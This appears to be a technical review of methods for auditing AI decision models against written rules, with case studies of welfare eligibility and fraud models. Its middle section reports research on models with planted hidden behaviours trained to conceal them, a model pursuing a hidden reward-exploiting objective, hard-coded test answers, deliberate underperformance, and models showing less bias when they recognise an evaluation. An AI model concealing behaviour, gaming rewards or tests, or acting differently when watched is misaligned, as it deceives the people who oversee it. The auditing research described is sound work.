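False alarms can improve the surrogate. *MLCheck* (Sharma, Demir and colleagues, 2021) fits a tree or a small neural network to a model's decisions, uses a solver to find cases where this surrogate breaks a requirement, and runs those cases on the model. If the model meets the requirement, the case is a false alarm, and the method adds it to the surrogate's training data, refits the surrogate and repeats. The type of surrogate can greatly affect how often the method finds violations. In one test on image classifiers with 100 inputs, the requirement was that a hidden trigger always forces a particular answer. The method found a violation in every run with a neural network as the surrogate, but in at most 20% of runs with a tree.

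The checker should start comparing before the surrogate is finished. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested networks that classify sequences of symbols against 138 specifications:

| Method | Specifications with a mistake found | Average queries to the network | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 286,063 | 92 seconds |
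| Finish the surrogate, then compare | 30 | 3,701,916 | 444 seconds |
| Compare at each stage of fitting | 109 | 28,318 | 21 seconds |

Random testing found mistakes for the most specifications, so it is worth doing wherever it is practical to run many queries. But the sequences it found averaged 111 symbols, while those found by comparison at each stage averaged 11, and a fault is much easier to identify in a short sequence.

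Missed divergences are harder to deal with, because the comparison finds only cases where the surrogate and the policy disagree. For example, a checker who compared only Gao and colleagues' rules with the correct labels would have missed about a third of the classifier's departures from those labels.

A checker could also skip the surrogate and fit a tree directly to the disagreements. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) does this for two versions of a model, and a checker could replace one version with the reference policy. In a loan example, the method produced four short rules, each covering 1 to 2% of cases. In tests on another dataset where the versions differed sharply, the trees found 84% of the disagreements, and 86% of the cases they flagged were real disagreements. Where the versions differed only slightly, both figures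 fell to 39%, even though the trees were still 93% accurate overall.

The checker can estimate what the comparison has missed by running the model on a random sample of cases where the surrogate and the policy agree. If the model matches the policy in every sampled case, the rule of three gives an upper limit on how often it diverges in such cases.

### Sorting by cause and consequence

A confirmed disagreement with the reference policy can have four causes, and each needs a different correction:

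| Cause | Evidence for it | What to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty formalisation | The text clearly supports the model's decision | The reference policy |
| Ambiguous text | Competent readers of the text reach different verdicts | The set of allowed verdicts, or the text |
| Labels that followed office practice | The text is clear, but caseworkers decided such cases as the model does | The labels, and perhaps the practice |
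| Model error | The text is clear, and past decisions followed it | The model |

The checker should rule out a faulty formalisation and an ambiguous text before examining the model, because a case with either problem is not a divergence. Ambiguity can be common even in rules that look exact. In the airline task that Nair and colleagues used, their logic program found two or three permitted answers in 94 of 300 cases.

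Office practice is easy to mistake for model error. If caseworkers used to accept women from age 55 under an informal concession, a model trained on their files would do the same. Its decisions would diverge from the written policy, and retraining it on those files would not correct them.

Retraining may also remove only some of the divergences. Kumar retrained the earthquake model under constraints on how three of the facts could affect its predictions. The new model still broke three of the four requirements, and its accuracy was 69.3%, down from 82.5%.

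To decide which divergences to fix first, the checker needs to know how many people each one affects, how badly, and in which direction. Wrongful awards and wrongful refusals should have separate totals, because they would cancel out in a net figure. In the worked example, wrongful refusals are only about a fifth of the divergences, but they may deserve attention first because they deny money to qualified people with the longest journeys and probably the highest fares.

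### What a report should state

A reader of the final report should be able to tell what the checker tried, on which population, and what remains unknown. For the worked comparison, the entries might be:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Version, prompt, settings and number of runs per claim |
| Reference policy | Formula used, including the choice that capital of exactly £3,000 disqualifies a claimant |
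| Cases tried | 160 claims: 40 from each of the three regions, and 40 from qualifying spouses of out-patients more than 75 miles away |
| Distribution | Facts drawn evenly from their ranges, among claimants who meet the other four conditions; not the office's real claims |
| Confirmed divergences | 91 wrongful awards and 40 wrongful refusals, listed by region with examples, causes and estimated shares |
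| False alarms | 29, all more than 75 miles from the hospital |
| Conditions untested | Contributions, spouse, absence and capital |

The tree handles the four conditions in the last row correctly, but they still count as untested because all 160 claimants met them. The model might have made the same decisions even if it ignored all four.

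## How often the methods recover a rule that was planted

When a checker fits a tree to a benefit model or asks the model for its rule, nobody can tell how close the answer is, because the effective rule isn't known in advance. Researchers therefore train a known rule into a model, or write one into its prompt, and score how well each method recovers it. Plunkett and colleagues trained known weights into GPT-4o, and O'Hare planted exceptions for spacecraft parts.

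Recovering a rule can mean four different things. Suppose a model awards the hospital-visit benefit to women from 55 instead of 60:

1. Predicting decisions means giving the model's verdict on new claims.
2. Naming the right fields means finding that the model uses age and sex.
3. Recovering thresholds means finding the 55.
4. Detecting that the policy is broken means producing a confirmed wrongful award, such as one to a woman of 57.

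A method can succeed at one of these and fail at another. For example, a description that leaves out age can predict 99% of decisions on ordinary claims, and a checker can find the woman of 57 without learning the age cut-off.

Planted rules are also more clearly defined than those a model learns from years of case files. In *AuditBench*, a collection of models with planted behaviours, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that training a model on one narrow behaviour may make that behaviour easier to find than one that emerged more diffusely. Planted behaviours vary in strength too. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) chose the seven AuditBench models they tested by how clearly each showed its planted behaviour compared with the original model.

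### Decision trees trained into small models

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) planted rules in 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Each rule is a random decision tree that answers yes or no using some of ten named fields. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car, and the fields include its brand, price and horsepower. A tree of depth 1 tests one field. A tree of depth 4 tests four fields on every path, and the cut-offs can differ from branch to branch. The researchers kept a model only if it followed its tree in more than 95% of test cases.

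A third of the models learned only to answer. Another third learned to add a true explanation, and the rest learned to add a false one that cited only fields the rule does not use. Zhong and colleagues varied the explanations because a tool that reads internal states can look useful when simply asking the model would have worked as well. They prove that such a tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

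√(*I* / 2),

where *I* is the information about the model's new decisions that the tool adds to the sampled decisions and the explanation. If those already reveal the rule, *I* is zero and the tool cannot help.

For each model, GPT-5.1 received ten random cases with the model's decisions, plus the output of one tool, and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to the other 90 cases. The score measures the rule's fidelity, which is the share of those 90 cases where the result matched the model's decision. To elicit an explanation, the researchers started the model's reply with its decision and the word "because", and let the model continue.

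| Added to the ten decisions | Models trained without explanations | Models trained on true explanations | Models trained on false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Elicited explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
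| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

A true explanation helped more than any internal tool. But a checker rarely knows whether an explanation is true, and relevance patching gave nearly the same accuracy in all three groups. The other internal tools helped little or not at all with the ten decisions.

Accuracy fell steeply as the rules got deeper. For models trained without explanations, predictions from the ten decisions alone were 94.4% accurate at depth 1 and 57.2% at depth 4, where all the methods in the table scored between about 57 and 61%. Copying the model's decision on the most similar of the ten cases scored 59.0%. A depth-4 tree has 16 end points, so ten cases cannot cover them all. Even a program built to assume that the rule was a decision tree, which took a vote among trees that fitted the ten cases, scored only 58.2%. The shortage of cases therefore probably explains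 most of the failure at this depth. With more cases, up to 50, every method improved and relevance patching's lead shrank.

### Naming the fields

Zhong and colleagues also scored whether each written rule named the right fields, using

*F*₁ = 2 × correct fields named / (all fields named + fields in the true rule).

If a model's rule uses age, sex and capital, and the description names age and distance, the score is 2 × 1 / (2 + 3) = 40%.

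For models trained without explanations, the average was 61.6% from the decisions alone and 78.4% with relevance patching. At depth 4, relevance patching raised the score for identifying fields from 34.0% to 56.7%, but prediction accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%. Knowing more of the fields improved the predictions only slightly because the written rule also needed the cut-offs and how its branches fit together. Elicited explanations scored 80.5% when true and 56.2% when false.

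Each tool gave each field an importance score. To find out why most internal tools failed, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in these scores different factors could explain. They analyzed the five two-valued fields in 80 of the car models.

| Tool | Explained by which field it is | Further share explained by whether the rule uses the field |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 55.5% |
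| Gradient attribution | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The logit lens scores depended mainly on which field was being scored. A field such as brand could score high in model after model, whether or not the model's rule used it. Probes have the same weakness. The autoencoder scores reflected neither the field nor whether the rule used it.

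The researchers then had an AI agent spend about 25 hours on 78 attempts to build a better method. The agent's best method scored 82.7% on the car models, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching, a difference within the margin of error.

Zhong and colleagues consider their test favourable to the tools because the fields have labels and the rules are short. But the tools had only ten random cases to work with, and in practice a checker can usually run many more and choose which ones.

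### Rules planted in the prompt

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested seven models built for fast decisions, such as routing requests or moderating content. These models return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. Delaunay gave them notes about minor medical complaints and a rule that overrode the medical facts, such as classifying a patient as "immediate" if the note contained the word "saffron". Some rules applied if either of two code words appeared (OR), and others only if both did (AND). Each model decided 50 cases of each type, once by choosing among three levels of urgency and once by answering a yes-or-no question.

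| Model | Parameters | OR, three levels | OR, yes or no | AND, three levels | AND, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 0.4 billion | 0% | 4% | 0% | 6% |
| Tev1 | 0.8 billion | 62% | 100% | 14% | 34% |
| d1 | 3 billion | 100% | 100% | 90% | 98% |
| Tev1 | 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 48% | 100% |
| Clef-Flash | 9 billion | 98% | 100% | 40% | 98% |
| Nimble | 9 billion | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
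| Clef | 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two of the larger models followed the AND rule almost perfectly when answering yes or no, but less than half the time when choosing among three levels. A checker should therefore ask the question in the same form the office uses. The models also usually applied the rule when a word in the note merely contained the code word, such as "velvetwood" when the code word was "velvet". They decided only 28 to 31% of such cases correctly.

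Delaunay next tested whether attribution methods could find the code words when a model had followed the rule. The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes one word at a time and measures the change in the model's probability. LIME deletes many combinations of words and fits a linear model to the results. KernelSHAP also deletes combinations, but weights them so that each word's score approximates its average contribution across all combinations. The table gives the share of top-ranked words that were code words.

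| Method | One code word | Either of two | Both of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 95–100% | 64% | 96–97% |
| LIME | 95–100% | 74% | 96–97% |
| KernelSHAP | 95–100% | 97–99% | 96–97% |

Leave-one-out fails on OR rules because the second code word still triggers the rule after the first is removed. The same problem arises when a benefit claimant fails two conditions.

A list of important words does not reveal whether the model needs one of them or both. For that, the checker can compare four versions of the note:

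interaction = *v*(both words) − *v*(first only) − *v*(second only) + *v*(neither),

where *v* is the probability of "immediate". An AND rule gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and an OR rule gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Once the right pair of words was known, the sign of this number identified the type of rule in 98 to 100% of cases.

This information can improve predictions. Delaunay asked Gemma 4 31B to predict the decisions of Tev1, a smaller model, on 55 notes. Given only importance scores, Gemma got 80% right and failed on all ten notes that lacked one of the two words an AND rule required. With the interactions added, it got 98% right, including all ten. Of three other predicting models, one improved by a similar amount and two barely improved.

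These results come from at most six cases per model for each type of rule. Methods that delete words are well suited to finding a rule triggered by a rare word. An age limit would be harder to recover, because deleting a claimant's age does not show where the cut-off is.

### Searching without knowing what to look for

The tests described so far gave the investigator a fixed set of fields, or a note short enough to test word by word. Sheshadri and colleagues tested open-ended discovery, where the investigator doesn't know which topic or situation matters. They trained one of 14 behaviours into each of 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, appear only in particular situations.

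Half the models learned their planted behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. All were then trained, by either a weaker or a stronger method, not to confess to it. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour, which is a generous standard.

| Available to the agent | Success |
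|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and automated writing of the user's turns | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated openings for the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three successful tools all used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. In two thirds of the runs where it was available, the agent never used it.

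How the target model had learned its behaviour mattered as much as the tool. The tools' average success rate was 51.3% on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment, and 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment. On the conversation-trained models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Text completion succeeded in over 80% of runs on the document-trained models, probably in part because it led them to reproduce text like their training documents. A benefit model trained on past decisions has no such documents to reproduce, so in that respect it is more like the conversation-trained models, but it usually hasn't been trained to hide its rule.

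Internal tools helped mainly with the easiest group, where they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a newer steering method that reached about 83 to 91% on the document-trained models, compared with 42 to 44% without steering. Text completion had already done about as well as the steering method on those models, without access to their internal states.

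The agents sometimes missed a planted behaviour even when a tool had found evidence of it. For a model that hard-codes the answers to programming tests, a sparse autoencoder picked out features about competitive programming, but the agents kept asking general coding questions and did not discover the hard-coding.

Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 auditing game by Marks and colleagues in which four teams of people investigated a model without knowing what its developers had planted. The model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the reward model, the system that scores answers during training. Three of the four teams found the objective. Skilled people can therefore uncover a concealed objective, but four attempts on one model are too few to estimate reliably how often they would succeed.

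Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tested a replica of that model. They used hundreds of other models with known behaviours to train a small add-on, designed to make any new model it is attached to describe what it has learned. The replica's answers revealed 16 of 52 behaviours with the add-on, up from 2 without it, but never stated the objective behind them. On AuditBench, agents with the add-on succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues' own figure for text completion is 58.0%, so the lead may be negligible.

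The add-on can also produce false confessions. With the add-on, two models that deliberately underperformed reported doing so in 33.0% of answers in a test for this behavior, but unrelated AuditBench models also reported it in 15.8%.

Once a checker suspects a particular behaviour, a method from Kane and colleagues may help confirm it. They fine-tune a small share of the model's parameters on blatant examples of the behaviour, expecting a model that already has the behaviour to learn it faster. The method distinguished five models with planted behaviours from matched controls, which ten prompting techniques had failed to do. The checker needs permission to fine-tune the model, and the researchers have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

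### Which kind of success the experiments measured

| Measure | Zhong and colleagues | Delaunay | Sheshadri and colleagues, and the auditing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting decisions | Yes, on 90 cases per model | Yes, on 55 notes for one model | No |
| Naming the right fields | Yes | Yes, as code words | Only as part of a general description |
| Recovering thresholds | Only through its effect on accuracy | No, the rules had no numbers | No |
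| Detecting a broken policy | No | Yes, by comparing decisions with the rule in the prompt | Partly: the behaviours were undesirable, but there was no written policy to compare with |

None of these experiments tested whether an investigator who has a written policy can find where a model departs from it. That task is easier in one way, because the policy supplies a list of conditions to test. The success rates for open-ended discovery are therefore most relevant to extra conditions, which the model applies but the policy doesn't list.

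A planted effect can also show how small a divergence a check can detect. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether applicants' names affected models' decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage, and found no effect that survived correction for multiple tests. They also planted gaps of known size in the triage rankings. They measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not distinguish gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. The published effects they were looking for were smaller than 0.10, so this control alone could not have ruled them out. For hiring, they needed a larger sample to exclude a ranking penalty of the published size.

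### Chosen cases and recognised tests

Random cases work poorly for testing the hospital-visit benefit. If a checker draws every fact evenly from its range, only about 1 claim in 370 qualifies, so ten random claims have about a 3% chance of including one that does. Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by balancing their rules so that 40 to 60% of the outcomes were "yes".

A checker who chooses each case after seeing the last result can do far better. They can start from a qualifying claim and halve the possible age range with each query. This locates a single cut-off between 0 and 100 in seven queries if the model answers consistently.

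In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) measured how much choosing the test cases helps when auditing a hate-speech classifier. They planted a bias by flipping training labels on comments about marginalised groups, which made the classifier worse at ranking those comments. Their method fits two surrogate models that both match the scores seen so far, one with the largest possible gap between groups and one with the smallest, then queries the comments on which the two disagree most. It needed 144 queries on average to estimate the gap to within 0.02, while random sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956. On a commercial model without a planted bias, the figures were 340 and 1,748. The method measures a gap that someone already suspects, so it would not find an unknown rule.

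Results could be worse in practice, because a biased model could appear to comply when it recognises a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that telling models a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the measured bias in almost all of them.

How often models recognise a fairness test depends on its design. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications side by side under different names, then asked what the request was for. The models described 89% of these requests as tests of fairness or bias, compared with 2% when the applications varied in quality and 0% when they were shown one at a time. The models also ranked the four identical applications equally every time, so that test could not have revealed a bias. The equal ranks may be due to the identical content, since models also gave equal ranks when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed.

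A checker can therefore reduce the risk by running the two versions of a counterfactual pair in separate conversations and writing them like ordinary claims. The checker can also compare the results with decisions the model made before the audit.

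## Benefits: checking eligibility and fraud models against the law

A checker can compare a public agency's deployed model only with the law, because nobody has planted a rule in the model. How much the law helps depends on the model's job. If the model decides whether a person is eligible for a benefit, the law lists the conditions, much like the six for the hospital-visit benefit. Other models select claimants for a fraud investigation, and the written policy seldom specifies whom to investigate. It often covers only which data the agency may use and which kinds of unequal treatment are unlawful.

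A single case can prove that an eligibility system diverges from the law, because refusing a person who meets every condition is illegal. With a fraud model, choosing to investigate one claimant over another breaks no rule by itself, so the checker has to show that the model uses a forbidden fact or a proxy for one, or that it burdens some group more than the law allows. Showing an unlawful burden on a group requires data on many people.

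### Stated reasons in CalFresh

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla worked on eligibility for CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme. By their account, CalFresh relies on hand-coded decision rules or a mix of automated screening and caseworkers' judgement, so they did not test a trained model. They tested the reasons that counties give in their decision letters, which a county would also have to supply if a trained model made the decision. Their method has four steps:

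1. Split the state's manual of CalFresh rules into provisions, and list the terms these use, such as gross income and household size.
2. Have o1, a language model from OpenAI, write each provision as a logical rule, and attach its paragraph number.
3. Take a case from the state's public register of appeal decisions. Have o1 translate the county's stated reason into the same terms, and add the facts of the case.
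4. Ask a logic solver whether the legal rules, the facts, the reason and the decision can all hold together.

If the letter conflicts with the law, the solver returns a small set of the conflicting provisions. A conflict means that the stated reason does not justify the decision, though the decision itself may still be right.

The researchers describe the case of a man who lived alone in San Diego County. In June 2020 the county told him that his benefits would stop because his gross income was over the limit for a household of one. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, a total of $2,678.41. The researchers used a limit of $2,082, and the solver found no conflict. When they changed the decision to "eligible" but kept the reason, the solver reported a conflict and named the income provision.

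The check did not cover the point the man raised at his hearing. He accepted the amounts but said he had heard that unemployment benefit would not count as income. Without it, he would have been far below the limit, so his case depended on this question. The rules do count unemployment benefit, under a different provision from the one the solver checked, and the total in the walk-through already included it. If the county had wrongly counted some other payment, the solver would have accepted that total too.

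The county's calculation used $1,354, the ordinary limit for one person. The $2,082 limit was for households with a status called modified categorical eligibility. The man was over both limits, but someone with $1,700 a month would be over only the lower one, so a reference policy has to specify who has that status. A dedicated test set for this condition should therefore cover both limits, with and without the status. Both limits applied only from October 2019 to September 2020, so a language model that learned another year's figures would apply the wrong limits.

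The full test used 50 cases, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. The researchers ran each case once unchanged and once with the decision flipped. The solver gave the expected answer every time in four of the categories and 90% of the time for student status. It was less precise in identifying the provision at fault, with *F*₁ scores from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. Naming the right provision along with two wrong ones would give a score of 0.5, since 2 × 1 / (3 + 1) = 0.5.

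These results are weak evidence of how well the solver would catch real faulty letters, because the researchers created every violation in the test by flipping a decision. A letter that approves a claim because the claimant's income is too high contradicts itself, and a reader could notice this without knowing the law. Faults such as an outdated limit or a wrongly counted payment are harder to spot. The researchers also assumed that all the original letters were sound. When the solver flagged an original student case, they counted it as the solver's error, although it could have been a real fault in the letter.

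### Rotterdam: editing every file

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a trained model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by fraud risk, and on average it investigated the 1,000 or so with the highest scores. The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 facts about each person, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments. It learned from past investigations that the city had labelled as fraud or no fraud.

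*Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, 2023) describes how journalists at Lighthouse Reports tested the model itself. The newsroom had sent more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries. No other city handed over as much as Rotterdam, which supplied the code, the list of variables and eventually the model file. Rotterdam refused to release the training data, but it sent charts of the data as a web page whose source code turned out to contain the records. The journalists never got the labels showing who had committed fraud.

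The journalists ran two tests on each of the 315 variables. The first compared existing groups in the data, such as men and women. The second applied the idea of a counterfactual pair to everyone at once. For gender, they made two copies of the data, set everyone's gender to "man" in one and "woman" in the other, ran both through the model and compared the scores. In both tests, they counted a person as high-risk if the score was in the top 10% for the training data.

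| Fact | Groups as they were | Only this fact changed |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | Average score 0.01 higher than men's | Almost 0.02 higher |
| Parent | About 1.7 times the expected share at high risk | 1.09 times, with one child |
| Dutch language requirement not passed | Almost twice as likely to be high-risk | More than 1.5 times as likely |

Changing only gender produced a larger gap than the one between actual men and women, because other differences between them partly offset the effect of being a woman. On synthetic data that imitated the training data, the model flagged men slightly more often than women, although changing gender to "woman" still raised the score. An auditor who compared only these flag rates could have concluded that the model did not disadvantage women. For parents, most of the gap came from other facts associated with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship.

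Age had the largest effect. The city's ranking of variables put it first, with nearly three times the importance of the next, but the ranking didn't show whether younger or older people scored higher. Editing age alone moved the average score between 0.45 and 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. A likely reason to distrust this rule is that the leaked records contained only 52 people under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880.

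Which of these rules conflicted with the law is less clear. Dutch authorities have broad legal freedom to profile people by sensitive characteristics when looking for welfare fraud, so the use of gender was not plainly forbidden. The case against the language variables is stronger. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has found that selecting people as high-risk by language "constitutes indirect discrimination on the basis of origin", and Rotterdam later acknowledged that these variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. Changing all the measures of Dutch proficiency from "strong" to "poor" made people about 2.2 times as likely to be classified as high-risk.

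Without the fraud labels, the journalists could not compare the model's errors between groups. Some of the edited records were also implausible, such as one describing a person over 60 with a young child. Braun and colleagues reran the tests on the synthetic data and got mostly similar results, but edits to synthetic records can be implausible too.

Some of the model's problems could be seen without running it. The Dutch Court of Audit had reviewed the variables and identified fluency in Dutch as one that could lead to discrimination. According to a WIRED story republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, Rotterdam paused the model in 2021 after outside auditors warned that some of its data risked biased results. The journalists' later experiment mainly contributed a measurement of how much each fact changed the scores.

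### Amsterdam: a readable model that still went wrong

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a trained model that flagged new welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports describes it as an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that people can read. It used only 15 facts, none of which explicitly stated a protected characteristic such as gender or race.

The city immediately handed over its code and documentation, but data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. The journalists therefore designed tests for the city to run, and the city returned only the number of people in each group whom the model had rightly or wrongly flagged or passed over. The journalists had to place some trust in these figures. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier data, though the journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the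 figures.

To find the wrong flags, the city ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had staff re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants show how much depends on the choice of measure:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
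| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The third row is the first multiplied by the second. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were more often justified, but the model flagged so many more of these applicants that a larger share of them faced a needless investigation. Dutch applicants fared worse by the second measure, and everyone else fared worse by the other three. Amsterdam chose the third because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports treats that choice as a question of values. A checker should write the chosen measure into the reference policy before looking at the results, since otherwise it is easy to pick one that the model passes.

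The city then gave different weights to Western and non-Western applicants in the training data and retrained the model. On the 2021–22 applications, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but there was a larger gap to the disadvantage of full-time parents. In a live pilot from June to August 2023, the retrained model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, and it didn't find problems much more reliably than caseworkers had. In November the city announced it would shelve the project.

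Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The threshold was probably too low, which would explain the extra flags but not the direction of the bias. The applicants in the pilot may have differed from the earlier ones. Investigators' judgements may also have shifted, which alone could change the error counts, because the city used those judgements to decide what was an error. The city found the bias by counting errors by group, and had to count again once the model was in use. Neither being able to read the model nor removing the protected facts revealed it.

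### The UK's model for benefit advances

New claimants of Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a trained classifier to flag requests that may be fraudulent, and a member of staff then decides whether to pay. No outsider has published tests of the model itself, and the public knows about it only from the department's own statistics.

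Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, used a freedom of information request to obtain an 11-page internal analysis of the system from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). The analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee then criticised DWP for doing too little to understand the effects of machine learning, and that DWP agreed to publish its analyses.

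The fairness assessment in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers April 2024 to March 2025. It gives two ratios for each group relative to a comparison group. The first compares how often the model referred the groups' requests to staff. The second compares how often those referrals were correct, meaning that staff refused to pay.

| Group | Compared with | Referral ratio | Correct-referral ratio |
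|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The ratio for people aged 66 and over was 49.24, but they made up only 0.1% of the data. To measure correct referrals, the department sensibly mixed in a random sample of low-risk requests and did not tell staff which requests the model had flagged, so they had less reason to defer to the model.

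DWP regards a result as good if both ratios are above 1 or both are below it. It therefore accepted the results for couples and for people who reported an illness. It judged the results for people over 45 and for non-UK nationals inconsistent, and said it would retrain the model. It also concluded that concern of discrimination was minimal and kept the model in use, partly because a flag on a legitimate request typically delayed payment by only a day.

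This standard is weaker than Amsterdam's. To apply Amsterdam's measure, let *a* be the referral ratio, *c* the correct-referral ratio and *q* the share of the comparison group's referrals that were correct. The group's rate of wrongful referral, relative to the comparison group's, is then

*a*(1 − *cq*) / (1 − *q*).

When *c* is below 1, this is always larger than *a*. People aged 55 to 65 were therefore wrongly referred more than 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44. Non-UK nationals, whose referrals were correct about as often as those of UK nationals, were wrongly referred about 2.3 times as often. For couples, the ratio depends on *q*. If more than about 21% of single claimants' referrals were correct, couples were wrongly referred more often than single people, even though DWP counts the result for couples as good.

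In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK after Brexit, reached a more favourable conclusion after examining classified information about the model. It accepted in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model, and took no further action. This can be true even though the model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often, because permitted facts may act as proxies for nationality. The IMA was also concerned only with citizens of the EU and a few neighbouring countries, while the published ratio covers all non-UK nationals.

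Outsiders cannot look for the proxy themselves, because DWP withholds the model's architecture and development data from the official record, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (December 2025). In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were upheld, and the rates by protected characteristic. The reply in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) gave no figures and said that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". DWP may not count a check by staff before payment as an investigation. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing another model to choose existing claims for review.

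### Evidence in court

Access matters in litigation too. Stewart (*Beyond Explanation*, 2026) reviewed 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 about algorithmic decisions in government benefits and six other fields. Stewart counted a case as successful if it led to a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

| Evidence about the system | Resolved cases | Successful |
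|---|---|---|
| Full: inputs, outputs, and the logic or comparable cases | 51 | 45 |
| Partial: outputs or overall patterns | 58 | 56 |
| None | 11 | 1 |

The main obstacle was getting evidence in 126 of the 168 cases, and the lack of any explanation in only about 7%. People who are given a reason may still be unable to check whether it is true, as with the CalFresh letters.

Stewart does not claim that access caused the successes, and the way cases were coded is another reason for caution. A borderline case counted as having partial access if the complainants could make a specific, testable claim, such as that a system penalised applicants over 50. Complainants with a strong case were therefore more likely to count as having access. The sample also contains few failures, since 85% of resolved cases succeeded, and a single researcher coded all the cases.

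Still, the pattern fits the three fraud models. In each case, outsiders learned of a disparity after someone obtained files or statistics. Analysts then used simple methods, either changing one fact and rerunning the model or counting flags and errors by group. None of these audits relied on a probe, a fitted surrogate or a model's explanation of its own behavior.

Stewart proposes a legal right to submit altered versions of one's own case and see whether the decision changes. This right would not require disclosure of the model's internals, and it would suit eligibility decisions. The man in San Diego could have submitted a version of his case without his unemployment benefit, seen that he then qualified, and focused his appeal on whether the benefit counted as income.

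The right would be less useful against a fraud model. Changing gender in Rotterdam's model moved the average score by about 0.02. That would leave most people on the same side of the cut-off, so one person's test would usually show nothing. Agencies would also object that fraudsters could use such queries to learn which claims escape a check. Stewart suggests limiting access in high-risk fields to licensed representatives. Amsterdam's arrangement may work better for fraud models. The agency runs an outsider's tests on everyone's records and releases only the totals, which can reveal a disparity between groups that no single claimant could detect.

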